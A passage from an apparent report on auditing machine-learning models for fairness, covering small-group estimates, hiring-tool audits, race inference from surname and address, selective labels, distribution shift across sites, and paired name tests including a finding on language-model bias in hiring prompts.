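σ² is the variance of groups' true rates around their predicted rates, and d is the variance in the group's observed rate due to chance. Suppose a hospital's model missed 12 of the 25 sick patients in one group, a false negative rate of 48%, but the rate predicted from similar groups is 25%. If groups typically differ from their predicted rates by five percentage points, σ² is 0.0025, and with 25 patients d is about 0.0075. The weight γ on the group's own rate is then 0.25, and the estimate is 31%. With 2,500 sick patients and the same false negative rate, γ would be 0.97 and the estimate 47%.

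Herlihy and colleagues estimated a model's performance for each group by pooling results across groups that shared a race, sex or age band, and by using clinical information. These estimates were much more accurate than ones made from each group's results alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer people. But the confidence intervals shrank by at most 20%, and for false negative rates they remained so wide that the researchers warned against concluding that the model served all groups equally.

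Pooling relies on the assumption that the small group resembles the groups whose data it is combined with. If the hospital's model does miss 48% of sick patients in that group, for a reason particular to them, an estimate of 31% hides much of the harm. Kawano and colleagues point out that the assumption matters most in the smallest groups, because their estimates depend most on data from other groups. It therefore makes sense to publish the raw count, 12 of 25, next to the pooled estimate.

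### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

Combining results from different jobs can also hide disparities. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose models score job applicants on how they play online games. Their data covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the four-fifths benchmark. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no ratio below 0.8.

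Bommasani and colleagues got a different result when they tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. By that standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

| Job family | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants |
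|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 16.7% of 48 | 11.5% of 61 |
| Management | 14.7% of 34 | 0% of 36 |
| Business and finance | 13.9% of 115 | 7.1% of 140 |
| Office and administrative support | 7.3% of 41 | 4.7% of 43 |
| Sales | 3.1% of 64 | 1.5% of 68 |
| All positions tested | 10.6% of 772 | 5.3% of 883 |

(The last row also covers smaller job families and the many positions with no recorded occupation.)

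These percentages include a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Without it, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6% of positions. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

The study probably understates the problem. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported theirs. Small groups also make disparities harder to detect in the remaining positions. If 46% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants were recommended for a position, a test with 30 Black applicants and a large white group would miss the disparity about three times in four.

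Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model it built, and outside researchers it had funded found that it had constrained seven models during training to avoid adverse impact. Those efforts did not prevent adverse impact on later applicants. The researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased, according to a summary by Stanford (2026). They also could not determine whom employers hired, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

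Totals can also hide disparities at individual stages of a process. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with Barcelona's public employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined each stage and found five disparities, including an adverse impact ratio of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs.

### When nobody has recorded group membership

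Many organisations do not know the race of the people their models assess. Some have never asked, and US law generally bars lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages. The most direct remedy is to ask people to volunteer their race, but few may answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given the company their race.

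People who answer may also differ from those who don't. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of sexual orientation, which some people reasonably hesitate to disclose. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants in each of two groups and surveys them afterwards. In group A, approved and refused applicants are equally likely to answer, but in group B, approved applicants are twice as likely to answer as refused ones. The survey would show approval rates of 40% in group A and 57% in group B, a gap of 17 points, even though the true rates are equal.

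Collecting more answers in the same way would not help. Kawano and colleagues simulated a survey of satisfaction with AI responses in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to enter the sample. As the sample grew, the error stayed the same, but the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, which made them more misleading. Asking people before the decision, or following up a random sample until nearly everyone answers, reduces the problem.

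A trusted third party can make people more willing to answer and keep the data away from those who make decisions. Airbnb and Meta use outside organisations in their fairness measurements. LinkedIn instead divides the work between two internal teams, one that holds the race data and another that holds the model's scores and outcomes. They match their records in encrypted form and decrypt only the group totals, so neither team sees a member's race and results together. Such a system protects privacy but does not correct errors in the race data.

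### Inferring race from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups. It starts with the racial mix of people with the same surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, in which r is race, s is surname and g is the area:

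P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. A particular area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black people and 4 in 10,000 of its white people. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6. A person with that surname who lives in the area therefore has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or about 27%, probability of being Black.

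BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues note that relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which breaks the assumption. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

Even a small share of errors can distort a measured gap. Suppose a lender approves 80% of 900 white applicants and 60% of 100 Black applicants, and inferring race mislabels 30 people in each group. The labels are then correct for 94% of applicants, but 30 of the 100 people labeled Black are white. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured approval rates are 79% and 66%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.

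The same number of errors can also make the gap look larger. Suppose the 30 Black applicants whom the method labels white live in affluent areas and have a 90% approval rate, while the 30 white applicants it labels Black live in poorer areas and have a 60% rate. The measured approval rates are then 81% and 51%, a gap of 30 points.

Researchers have found both effects in real data. Xin and colleagues review two mortgage studies in which BISG overstated racial gaps. For small-business loans, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a gap of 1.4 percentage points with BISG, compared with 2.3 points when researchers inferred race from photographs. It also reports that estimates from the common BISG methods do not necessarily approach the true gap as the data grows. More accurate guesses about individuals do not reliably improve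 estimates of the gap either, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard method gives biased estimates unless the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. But testers are often looking for racial differences among such people, such as a lender treating Black and white neighbours with the same surname differently.

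Corrections replace this assumption with others. One method, BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, address and other recorded facts are taken into account. This assumption could fail if loan officers react to the name itself. Testers can also report the range of gaps consistent with the data. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes a limit on how much errors in inferred group membership could have distorted a measured gap. Where the law permits, the organisation can ask a random sample of people for their race and check the inferences against their answers.

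Missing demographic labels can also change which model an audit recommends. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) advises auditors to report how often the recommendation changes when they retrain with only the random seed changed. Without that baseline, readers may attribute ordinary variation between training runs to missing data. Auditors should also publish results for each group, because a gap between groups can narrow when a model gets worse for everyone.

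### Selective labels

Outcomes may be unknown even when group membership is known. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that tests using only the observed outcomes can overstate accuracy where it matters most.

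Suppose a bank wants to replace its current lending rule with a model that predicts repayment. It tests the model on past applicants and compares the groups' false negative rates (how often the model refuses people who would repay).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved under the old rule | 800 | 500 |
| Of these, repaid | 720 | 450 |
| Of those who repaid, refused by the model | 72 | 45 |
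| False negative rate on known outcomes | 10% | 10% |
| Refused under the old rule, outcome unknown | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, also refused by the model | 160 | 400 |
| Possible true false negative rate | 9% to 26% | 8% to 52% |

The model treats the groups equally on the known outcomes, but nobody knows how many of the 500 refused applicants in group B would have repaid. The model would also refuse 400 of them and accept the other 100. In the worst case, all of the 400 would have repaid and none of the 100, so the model would refuse 445 of 850 people who would repay, or 52%. In the best case, only the 100 would have repaid, and it would refuse 45 of 550, or 8%. The range is wider for group B because the old rule refused more of its members.

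These ranges assume nothing about why the bank refused people, but they are often too wide to support a conclusion. Testers can narrow them by assuming, for instance, that refused applicants would have repaid no more often than approved ones with similar records. Anyone who doubts the assumption can then see how much the conclusion depends on it.

A stronger assumption, called missing at random, gives a single estimate. It holds that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics would repay at the same rate. Suppose the bank approved 120 of 600 applicants with low credit scores, and 84 of the 120 repaid. Each approved applicant is then weighted to count as five, so the estimate is that 420 of the 600 would have repaid. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something not in the records, such as an impression from an interview. The method also requires overlap,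 meaning that the bank approved at least some applicants of every kind. If it never lent to anyone below a certain score, there are no approved applicants to represent the people below that score.

The bank could avoid both assumptions by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, much as the US tax authority audits random taxpayers for research. It would have to accept more defaults, and the sample would need enough people from each group. A court could hardly do the same, because it would have to release defendants it considers dangerous.

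Selective labels also complicate the search for a less discriminatory alternative, because two variants that look equally fair on approved applicants may treat refused applicants very differently. The selection-rate gap is an exception, since calculating it requires no outcomes. Liu and colleagues show that when testers measure fairness by selection rates and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, they can sometimes use the data to prove that a better rule than the current one exists. Testers can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

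## Testing across places, periods and population mixes

A model that treats two groups alike where its developers tested it may treat them differently elsewhere. Suppose an agency uses a fraud check in two cities and the countryside around them, and the check flags 10% of people in urban areas and 40% in rural areas, regardless of group.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: share living in rural areas | 20% | 20% |
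| Group A: selection rate | 16% | 16% |
| Group B: share living in rural areas | 30% | 60% |
| Group B: selection rate | 19% | 28% |
| Selection-rate gap | 3 points | 12 points |

In the second city the rate for group B is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40%, or 28%. An agency with a limit of five points would approve the model on data from the first city, but the same model would exceed the limit in the second. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on.

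### What can change

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024), a paper on fairness results that fail to hold outside the test sample, describes four kinds of shift. The mix of groups can change, as when a lender expands into a town with more older applicants. The features can change, like the rural share above. Base rates can change, as when a recession raises defaults. The relation between features and outcome can also change, so that the same facts about a person imply a different risk. For example, a missed payment might predict default less well after a government lets borrowers pause their payments.

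Each kind of shift affects some fairness measures but not others. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which a gap stays the same. The following pattern comes from those conditions, with some algebra for the false discovery rate, and assumes that only one thing changes and the threshold stays fixed.

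| What changes | Gap in selection rates | Gaps in false positive and false negative rates | Gap in false discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups compared | Same | Same | Same |
| Features within a group, while the same features imply the same risk | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Base rate within a group, while people with the same outcome have the same mix of features | Can change | Same | Can change |
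| Relation between features and outcome, while the features stay the same | Same | Can change | Can change |

The last row shows that monitoring only selection rates can miss a rise in errors. If the features stay the same, so do the model's decisions and the selection-rate gap, even if many more of those decisions are now wrong. The first row assumes a fixed threshold. If an office instead investigates the highest-scoring 5% of all applicants, its threshold moves whenever the mix of groups changes, and the gaps can change too.

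Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out the third row in detail. A group's selection rate combines correct and wrong flags:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a model catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else in both groups, and both base rates are 20%. It selects 20% of each group. If group B's base rate rises to 40%, the model selects 30% of group B, 10 points more than group A. The false positive and false negative rates are still equal across groups, but the false discovery rate for group B falls from 40% to 20%, so flags on its members are more reliable than flags on group A. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model better than chance cannot keep selection rates equal through such a change unless the two groups' base rates move in one particular ratio,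 which in this example means by the same amount.

Error rates may therefore be the safer measure where base rates are likely to change, provided that people with a given outcome look the same in the data as before. In a recession, though, people with good credit records may start to default, and a model trained on earlier defaulters will miss more of the new ones. Asiaee and Aryan tested their results on synthetic data and on real records resampled to fit the assumption. The experiments confirm the algebra but cannot show how often real changes in base rates fit that assumption.

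### Ways to test for a shift

An organisation with data from several sites can train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat this for each site. With six hospitals, this produces six estimates of the gap between groups at a hospital the model has never seen. The test captures whatever mixture of shifts exists among those hospitals, including differences in how features relate to the outcome. It assesses the training method rather than the final model, because the deployed model will normally have been trained on data from all six. As with small groups, chance alone produces differences between sites. If the true false positive rate were 20% for both groups at all ten sites in a test, and each site had 200 people without the outcome in each group, the largest measured gap would typically exceed seven percentage points.

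To test across time, developers can train on cases from 2019 to 2022 and test on cases from 2023. They have to use each record as it stood when the decision was made, because later updates would give the model information that was not available at the time. They also have to wait for outcomes. Catalonia's prison tool predicts returns to prison within five years, so the newest group of prisoners with complete outcomes left prison at least five years ago.

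External data, from an organisation that had no part in building the model, are a harder test. Performance often drops. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of people without a condition whom the model correctly clears). That figure is for patients overall, so it does not show whether some groups lost more than others. Ready-made external data may also cover few places. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) examined the datasets from 249 competitions and found limited geographic representation, and unclear licences and access conditions that hinder reuse.

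Testers can imitate another population without collecting new data by reweighting the test set. Each person gets a weight equal to their category's share of the new population divided by its share of the test set. Suppose the agency's test set from the first city includes 1,000 members of group B, of whom 300 live in rural areas. In the second city, 60% of group B is rural, so rural members get a weight of 60/30, or 2, and urban members get a weight of 40/70, or 0.57. The weighted selection rate is 28%, so the agency could have predicted the 12-point gap before launching there.

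The method assumes that rural people in the second city resemble those in the first. It can correct for a different mix of groups or features, but it cannot reveal a change in the relation between features and outcome. Weighting also makes the sample less informative, because a few people can receive large weights. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 700 here, but would be about 136 if only 50 of the 1,000 people had lived in rural areas.

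*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) similarly uses reweighting to simulate a change in group shares on income and recidivism data, without retraining the model. The target population can also be hypothetical. Black, Gillis and Hall support a proposal for regulators to test lending models on an invented set of applicants that the lender has not seen. Keeping the set secret makes it harder to tune a model to pass. They note that developers can still overfit to a hidden test, which a regulator could counter by updating the set regularly.

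Sometimes a new site can supply features and group membership but no outcomes yet. Those data are enough to measure the selection-rate gap, but measures that depend on outcomes require an assumption, such as that the model's error rates are unchanged. If the model above selects 30% of group B at the new site, and its true and false positive rates are still 60% and 10%, the group's base rate there is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 40%, and the false discovery rate is (0.10 × 0.60) / 0.30, or 20%.

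Asiaee and Aryan use estimates of this kind to reset each group's threshold for the new site. On resampled census records, the new thresholds cut the gap in selection rates from 18.9 percentage points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. On synthetic data, they also widened the gap in error rates from about 3 points to about 15.

### Income and mortgage models in new places

The standard evidence on geography comes from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which built prediction tasks from US census surveys. One task, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, has about 1.7 million records for 2018 alone. Models trained on one state and tested on the other 49 varied substantially from state to state in both accuracy and the racial gap in selection rates. Adjusting a model's thresholds to equalise selection rates in the state it was trained on did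 not reliably equalise them in the others. The adjustment lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

Time had less effect. Ding and colleagues trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the selection-rate gap hardly moved, with or without a fairness correction. However, the economy grew steadily over those four years, and opposite changes in different states can cancel out in a national figure. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested state-level models from 2014 on 2018 data and found that gaps could grow as accuracy fell.

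One response is to build a separate model for each place. Ding and colleagues compared a single national model with 50 state models, adjusting the thresholds of both to equalise selection rates for Black and white people. Both approaches brought the national gap below one percentage point, but the state models were more accurate (80.2% against 79.2%). Adjusting each state's model also targets the gap within that state, whereas a national adjustment can leave gaps in individual states that cancel out in the total. However, a small state or a single hospital may not have enough data for its own model.

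Black, Gillis and Hall tested whether the variant that looks fairest in one place still looks fairest in another. They trained four types of model on mortgage applications from the county that contains Boston, aiming to keep the selection-rate gap small, and then applied the models to a more rural part of the region. They did the same with the income task, training the models on data from California and applying them to data from Tennessee.

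| Selection-rate gap | Boston's county | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.81% | 12.07% | 7.83% | 10.22% |
| Logistic regression | 8.69% | 30.63% | 3.52% | 9.66% |
| Random forest | 1.02% | 5.94% | 8.81% | 12.74% |
| Support vector machine | 1.12% | 2.68% | 3.26% | 11.48% |

All eight gaps grew after the move, and the fairest model changed in both exercises. The logistic regression's gap on mortgage data rose by 22 points even though its accuracy improved from 82% to 92%, so a lender that checked only accuracy would have considered the move a success.

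The change of ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the reported accuracies, the test set for Boston's county probably had only about 127 people. If the models approved around nine in ten applicants, each gap would have a margin of error of at least 10 points, far more than the 0.1 points separating the random forest from the support vector machine. Fairness results can also change between random splits of the same data. A rise of 22 points is much harder to attribute to chance. The income test sets were far larger, with nearly 10,000 people in California and 3,400 in Tennessee, so most of the growth there is probably real. However, the two fairest models in California were too close to rank with confidence.

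### Whether the fairest X-ray model stays fairest

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used thousands of models instead of four, so they could measure how well fairness at one hospital predicts fairness at others. They trained 3,456 models to detect four findings, such as fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models differed in training method, settings and random seed. They then tested the models on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They compared how often the models missed a disease or declared an ill patient healthy, the error most likely to delay treatment, by age, race, sex, and race and sex combined.

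Models that performed well overall in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the age gap in Boston and the age gap elsewhere was 0.98 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For collapsed lungs, compared by race and sex combined, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of finding and grouping, five had negative correlations and three had positive ones below 0.5. Choosing the fairest model in Boston would therefore have helped in about half of the cases and done little good, or some harm, in the rest.

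Yang and colleagues next looked for a better rule for choosing a model when only the home data are available. They kept the models with good overall performance in Boston and compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and grouping. They judged each rule against the model that turned out to be fairest at the external site. Picking the model whose internal representation of an image contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

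This rule is promising, but the reported p-value, below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstates the evidence for it. A comparison of 42 results with 42 others cannot produce a p-value that small, so the researchers probably calculated it from the 1,000 random resamples they drew from their results. The 42 settings also share datasets and models, so they are not independent. The rule has a medical limit too, because sex or age can be a real cause of disease, and a model that ignores it may diagnose less well. Yang and colleagues also set thresholds separately for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the original threshold could see different gaps.

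Their analysis of individual groups is useful whichever rule developers use. One model, trained in California to identify healthy X-rays, had almost no gap between the sexes there but a gap of 3.2 percentage points in Boston. The share of ill women it declared healthy had risen by 3.9 points, and the share of ill men by 0.8. The gap alone would not have shown that both sexes were worse off. With the separate figures, developers would also know to look first at what had changed for women.

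### Working out what has shifted

The remedy for a growing gap depends on its cause, which Schrouff and colleagues devised tests to identify. They first draw a diagram of how different factors influence each other. For example, age affects both which skin diseases people have and how their skin looks in photographs. For each factor, they then reweight the data to balance whatever influences it and check whether the factor still differs between the old site and the new one. If a disease is more common at the new site only because patients there are older, the difference should disappear once the ages are balanced.

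Schrouff and colleagues applied the tests to a model that identified skin conditions from photographs. The model was trained on 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states, where its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The tests showed that almost everything differed between the two datasets. The Colombian patients were older, some skin conditions were more common or less common than in the US data among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for patients with the same condition. None of the requirements for fairness to carry over from the US to Colombia were met.

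Their second example used a model that predicted which intensive-care patients at a single hospital would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on 17,641 patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 from cardiac units. Its accuracy differed by about seven points between age groups in both settings, but the disadvantaged ages were different. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worst served in the general units and among the better served in the cardiac units. When the researchers corrected the predictions using data from the general units, the difference fell to 0.8 points there but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units. A correction fitted to one pattern of errors can make another pattern worse, so an organisation needs to retest a corrected model wherever it plans to use it.

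The tests need data from the new site and can miss a shift when there are few cases. The conclusions also depend on the diagram, which may omit something important. In the intensive-care example, the reason for a patient's admission accounted for most of the differences, but the model's data did not include it.

### What theoretical bounds assume

Some researchers try to calculate in advance how much fairness could deteriorate. Chen and colleagues prove bounds of this form:

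new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over groups of (sensitivity × largest possible shift)

The sensitivity is the most that the gap can grow for each unit of shift in a group's data. For the model that catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of other people, if only base rates can change, each point of change in a group's base rate moves its selection rate by 0.6 − 0.1, or half a point. If the gap is now 3 points and neither base rate can move by more than 10 points, the gap can grow to at most 3 + 5 + 5, or 13 points. To guarantee a gap of no more than 5 points, the organisation would have to know that neither base rate could move by more than 2 points.

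Such bounds are hard to use because they assume a known limit on the shift in each group, and the simpler versions also assume a particular kind of shift. An organisation with enough data from the new place to set that limit can usually measure the selection-rate gap there directly. Without such data, it has to guess, perhaps from the largest difference between its existing sites. A bound can still show that a plan is risky, for instance if ordinary yearly changes in base rates would be enough to push the gap above the maximum the organisation allows. Chen and colleagues report that they could estimate bounds on real data even when their simplifying assumptions held only approximately.

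Newer methods have similar limits. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) proposes an audit that calculates the worst unfairness across all populations within a set distance of the test data. In 10,000 trials on a credit dataset, each with a model trained on 1,000 records, this worst-case figure usually exceeded the true one, as a cautious estimate should. But the true figure came from the full dataset from which those records were drawn, so the trials tested protection against an unlucky sample and did not involve a new place.

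Other methods return a model only if they can guarantee its fairness. One of these, Shifty, found no solution in up to five of ten runs in some experiments in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. Returning no model may be appropriate when the data cannot support a guarantee, but it leaves the organisation without a model to use. Black, Gillis and Hall point out that some methods for making fairness robust require a complete causal account of the data, and that others lose a lot of accuracy by guarding against a very wide range of populations.

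### The best average or the best worst case

Once an organisation has results from several sites, it may find that no variant is fairest at all of them. Suppose two variants are equally accurate and have these gaps in false positive rates:

| Site | Share of decisions | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60% | 2 points | 5 points |
| Suburbs | 30% | 2 points | 5 points |
| Rural district | 10% | 12 points | 6 points |
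| Weighted average | | 3.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Worst site | | 12 points | 6 points |

Variant 1 has the smaller average gap, and variant 2 has the smaller worst-case gap. The average suits an organisation that knows where it will use the model and can keep it out of the rural district, or use another variant there. The worst case matters more if the model will go to unknown places, or if the harm is serious enough that a small gap in the city cannot make up for a large one elsewhere. It is especially relevant to a company that sells a model to hospitals, because each hospital's patients experience only the gap at that hospital. The average should ignore the direction of each gap, because otherwise a gap of eight points against group A in one place and eight points against group B in another would average to zero.

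Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, extend the worst-case approach by proposing that activists, journalists, ethics teams and others each assemble a stress test. A system would count as fair, with respect to those tests, only if it passed all of them. Anyone who hears a claim of fairness should ask, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" This approach gives people outside the company a say in what counts as a failure. However, one badly assembled test can block a good model, so the organisers also need a way to challenge tests.

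Another weakness of worst-case rules is that a single difficult site can decide the result. Suppose a fourth site has gaps of 13 points under variant 1 and 14 under variant 2. Variant 1 then has the better worst case by one point, even though its gap in the rural district is six points larger. One remedy is to compare each variant with the best one available at the same site, as Yang and colleagues did. Variant 1 is at most six points worse than the best available and variant 2 at most three, so this comparison favours variant 2.

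An organisation can reasonably set a limit that each variant must meet at every site, after allowing for sampling error, and then choose the variant with the best average among those that pass. With a limit of eight points and only the first three sites, it would choose variant 2. If no variant passes at every site, the organisation can restrict where it uses the model or build a local version.

### Places unlike the test sites

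Even a good worst-case result covers only the sites tested. If those n sites were a random sample of all the places where an organisation might use the model, the chance that the next place had a larger gap than any of them would be one in n + 1. That is 17% with five sites and 5% with 19. But test sites are rarely a random sample. They tend to have good records and staff with time for research, and the model may do worse in places that lack both.

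Reweighting only changes how much the people already in the test set count. If no test site serves recent migrants with short credit histories, reweighting cannot show how the model treats them, and neither can adding more sites of the same kind. A new site is most useful when it differs from the others in a way that could plausibly affect the model, such as who lives there, how staff record outcomes or what equipment they use.

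Conditions can also change after launch, partly because people respond to the model. In live use, Amsterdam's welfare model showed a different bias from the one its developers had tested for. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where an organisation expects to use a model. Black, Gillis and Hall suggest that companies selling models to many customers supply a simple tool for testing fairness on local data, including a way to label a few cases by hand.

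Even a small local test can detect a large failure. In the example at the start of this section, testing the model on about 180 people from each group in the second city would have given the agency an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gap.

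## Testing across conditions of use and operating settings

A model's results depend on how people use it. Job applicants may record spoken answers in a quiet bedroom or on a noisy bus, and police may search a face database with a sharp portrait or a blurred still from a security camera. Results also depend on the settings the organisation chooses, such as the threshold or the wording of a language model's instructions. Any of these conditions or settings can harm one group more than another while barely changing average performance.

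### Crossing groups with conditions

To find such a harm, testers measure every group under every condition. Suppose a hiring model that scores recorded answers wrongly rejects these shares of qualified applicants:

| | Quiet recording | Noisy recording | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Accent B | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

Noise adds nine points more for accent B than for accent A. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. A tester would miss it by reporting only the average increase (10.5 points if the groups are equally large) or by recording everybody in a quiet room, where the gap between the accents is one point.

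The group that noise affects more can depend on whether the increase in error is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If noise raised the rate of wrongful rejection from 2% to 6% for accent A and from 8% to 16% for accent B, accent B would have the larger increase in points (8 versus 4), but accent A's rate would triple while accent B's doubled. Points are usually the better guide, because they show how many more people in every hundred the model would wrongly reject.

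Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many recordings as detecting an equally large gap between two groups, because an interaction involves four rates instead of two. Testing the same people under both conditions reduces the number of recordings needed. For an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point interaction above, testers would need about 650 people per accent if each person made one recording. They would need about 180 per accent if each person made one recording in each condition, assuming that everyone rejected in quiet conditions is also rejected in noise.

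One group may also encounter a condition more often than another. If 20% of applicants with accent A and 50% of those with accent B record in noisy places, the overall false negative rates are 5.2% and 12.5%. If 20% of each group recorded in noisy places, the rates would be 5.2% and 8.0%. So 4.5 points of the 7.3-point gap arise because applicants with accent B record in noisy places more often, which the employer could address by offering quiet rooms. The other 2.8 points would remain until someone improved the model.

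### Lighting and pedestrian detection

Poor light makes it harder for pedestrian detectors to find people in images from a car's cameras. Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images, which they labelled by the pedestrians' apparent sex, age and skin tone. In the first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), detection accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones, and the gap grew in images with low brightness or contrast. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, instead emphasises that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and that detection differed significantly between the sexes at night.

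The skin-tone result needs some caution, partly because of this change of emphasis and partly because the researchers could label the skin tone of only 3,513 pedestrians, compared with 20,115 for age. Skin tone is hardest to judge in dark images, so the combination of group and condition that matters most probably has the fewest usable cases.

Real photographs also differ in ways other than lighting. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, used photographs and a driving simulator to study darkness and fog, and found that detection also depended on factors such as the pedestrian's distance from the car. If pedestrians with one skin tone stood farther away in the night-time photographs, a tester could mistake the effect of distance for an effect of skin tone. A simulator can keep the pedestrian and the distance fixed while changing only the weather. But it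 may not reproduce how a real camera performs in the dark, so developers need both kinds of test.

### Changing only the name

A paired test keeps a case the same and changes only a signal of group membership. For example, testers might submit 1,000 CVs to a hiring model twice, once under a name common in group A and once under a name common in group B.

| | Invited under B name | Rejected under B name |
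|---|---|---|
| Invited under A name | 280 | 50 |
| Rejected under A name | 20 | 650 |

The model invites 33% of the CVs under A names and 30% under B names. If these rates came from two separate samples of 1,000 applicants, chance could easily produce the three-point gap. In the paired test, only 70 CVs received different answers under the two names, with 50 invited only under the A name and 20 only under the B name. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 1,000 tests.

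The table shows that 7% of decisions changed with the name, more than twice the gap in invitation rates. If the 70 CVs had split evenly, the gap would have been zero, but the same number of decisions would have changed. Some changes may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Testers can measure this randomness by submitting some CVs twice under the same name.

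Paired tests miss anything that goes along with group membership in real life but stays fixed in the test. A model that never receives names automatically passes a test that changes only names, even if it gives lower scores to people who took career breaks to raise children. Names can also suggest class, age or religion, so a gap in scores between two names does not prove that race caused it. Using many names for each group helps. Because both versions of a CV describe the same qualifications, the test also cannot show whether the model's errors fall equally on real applicants from each group. To find that out, an employer has to compare their outcomes.

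### Realistic context in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling language models not to discriminate when screening job applicants failed to remove bias once the prompt looked more like one from a real employer. Earlier studies had suggested that this simple instruction could work. When the prompt included details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The bias appeared in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in models with downloadable weights.

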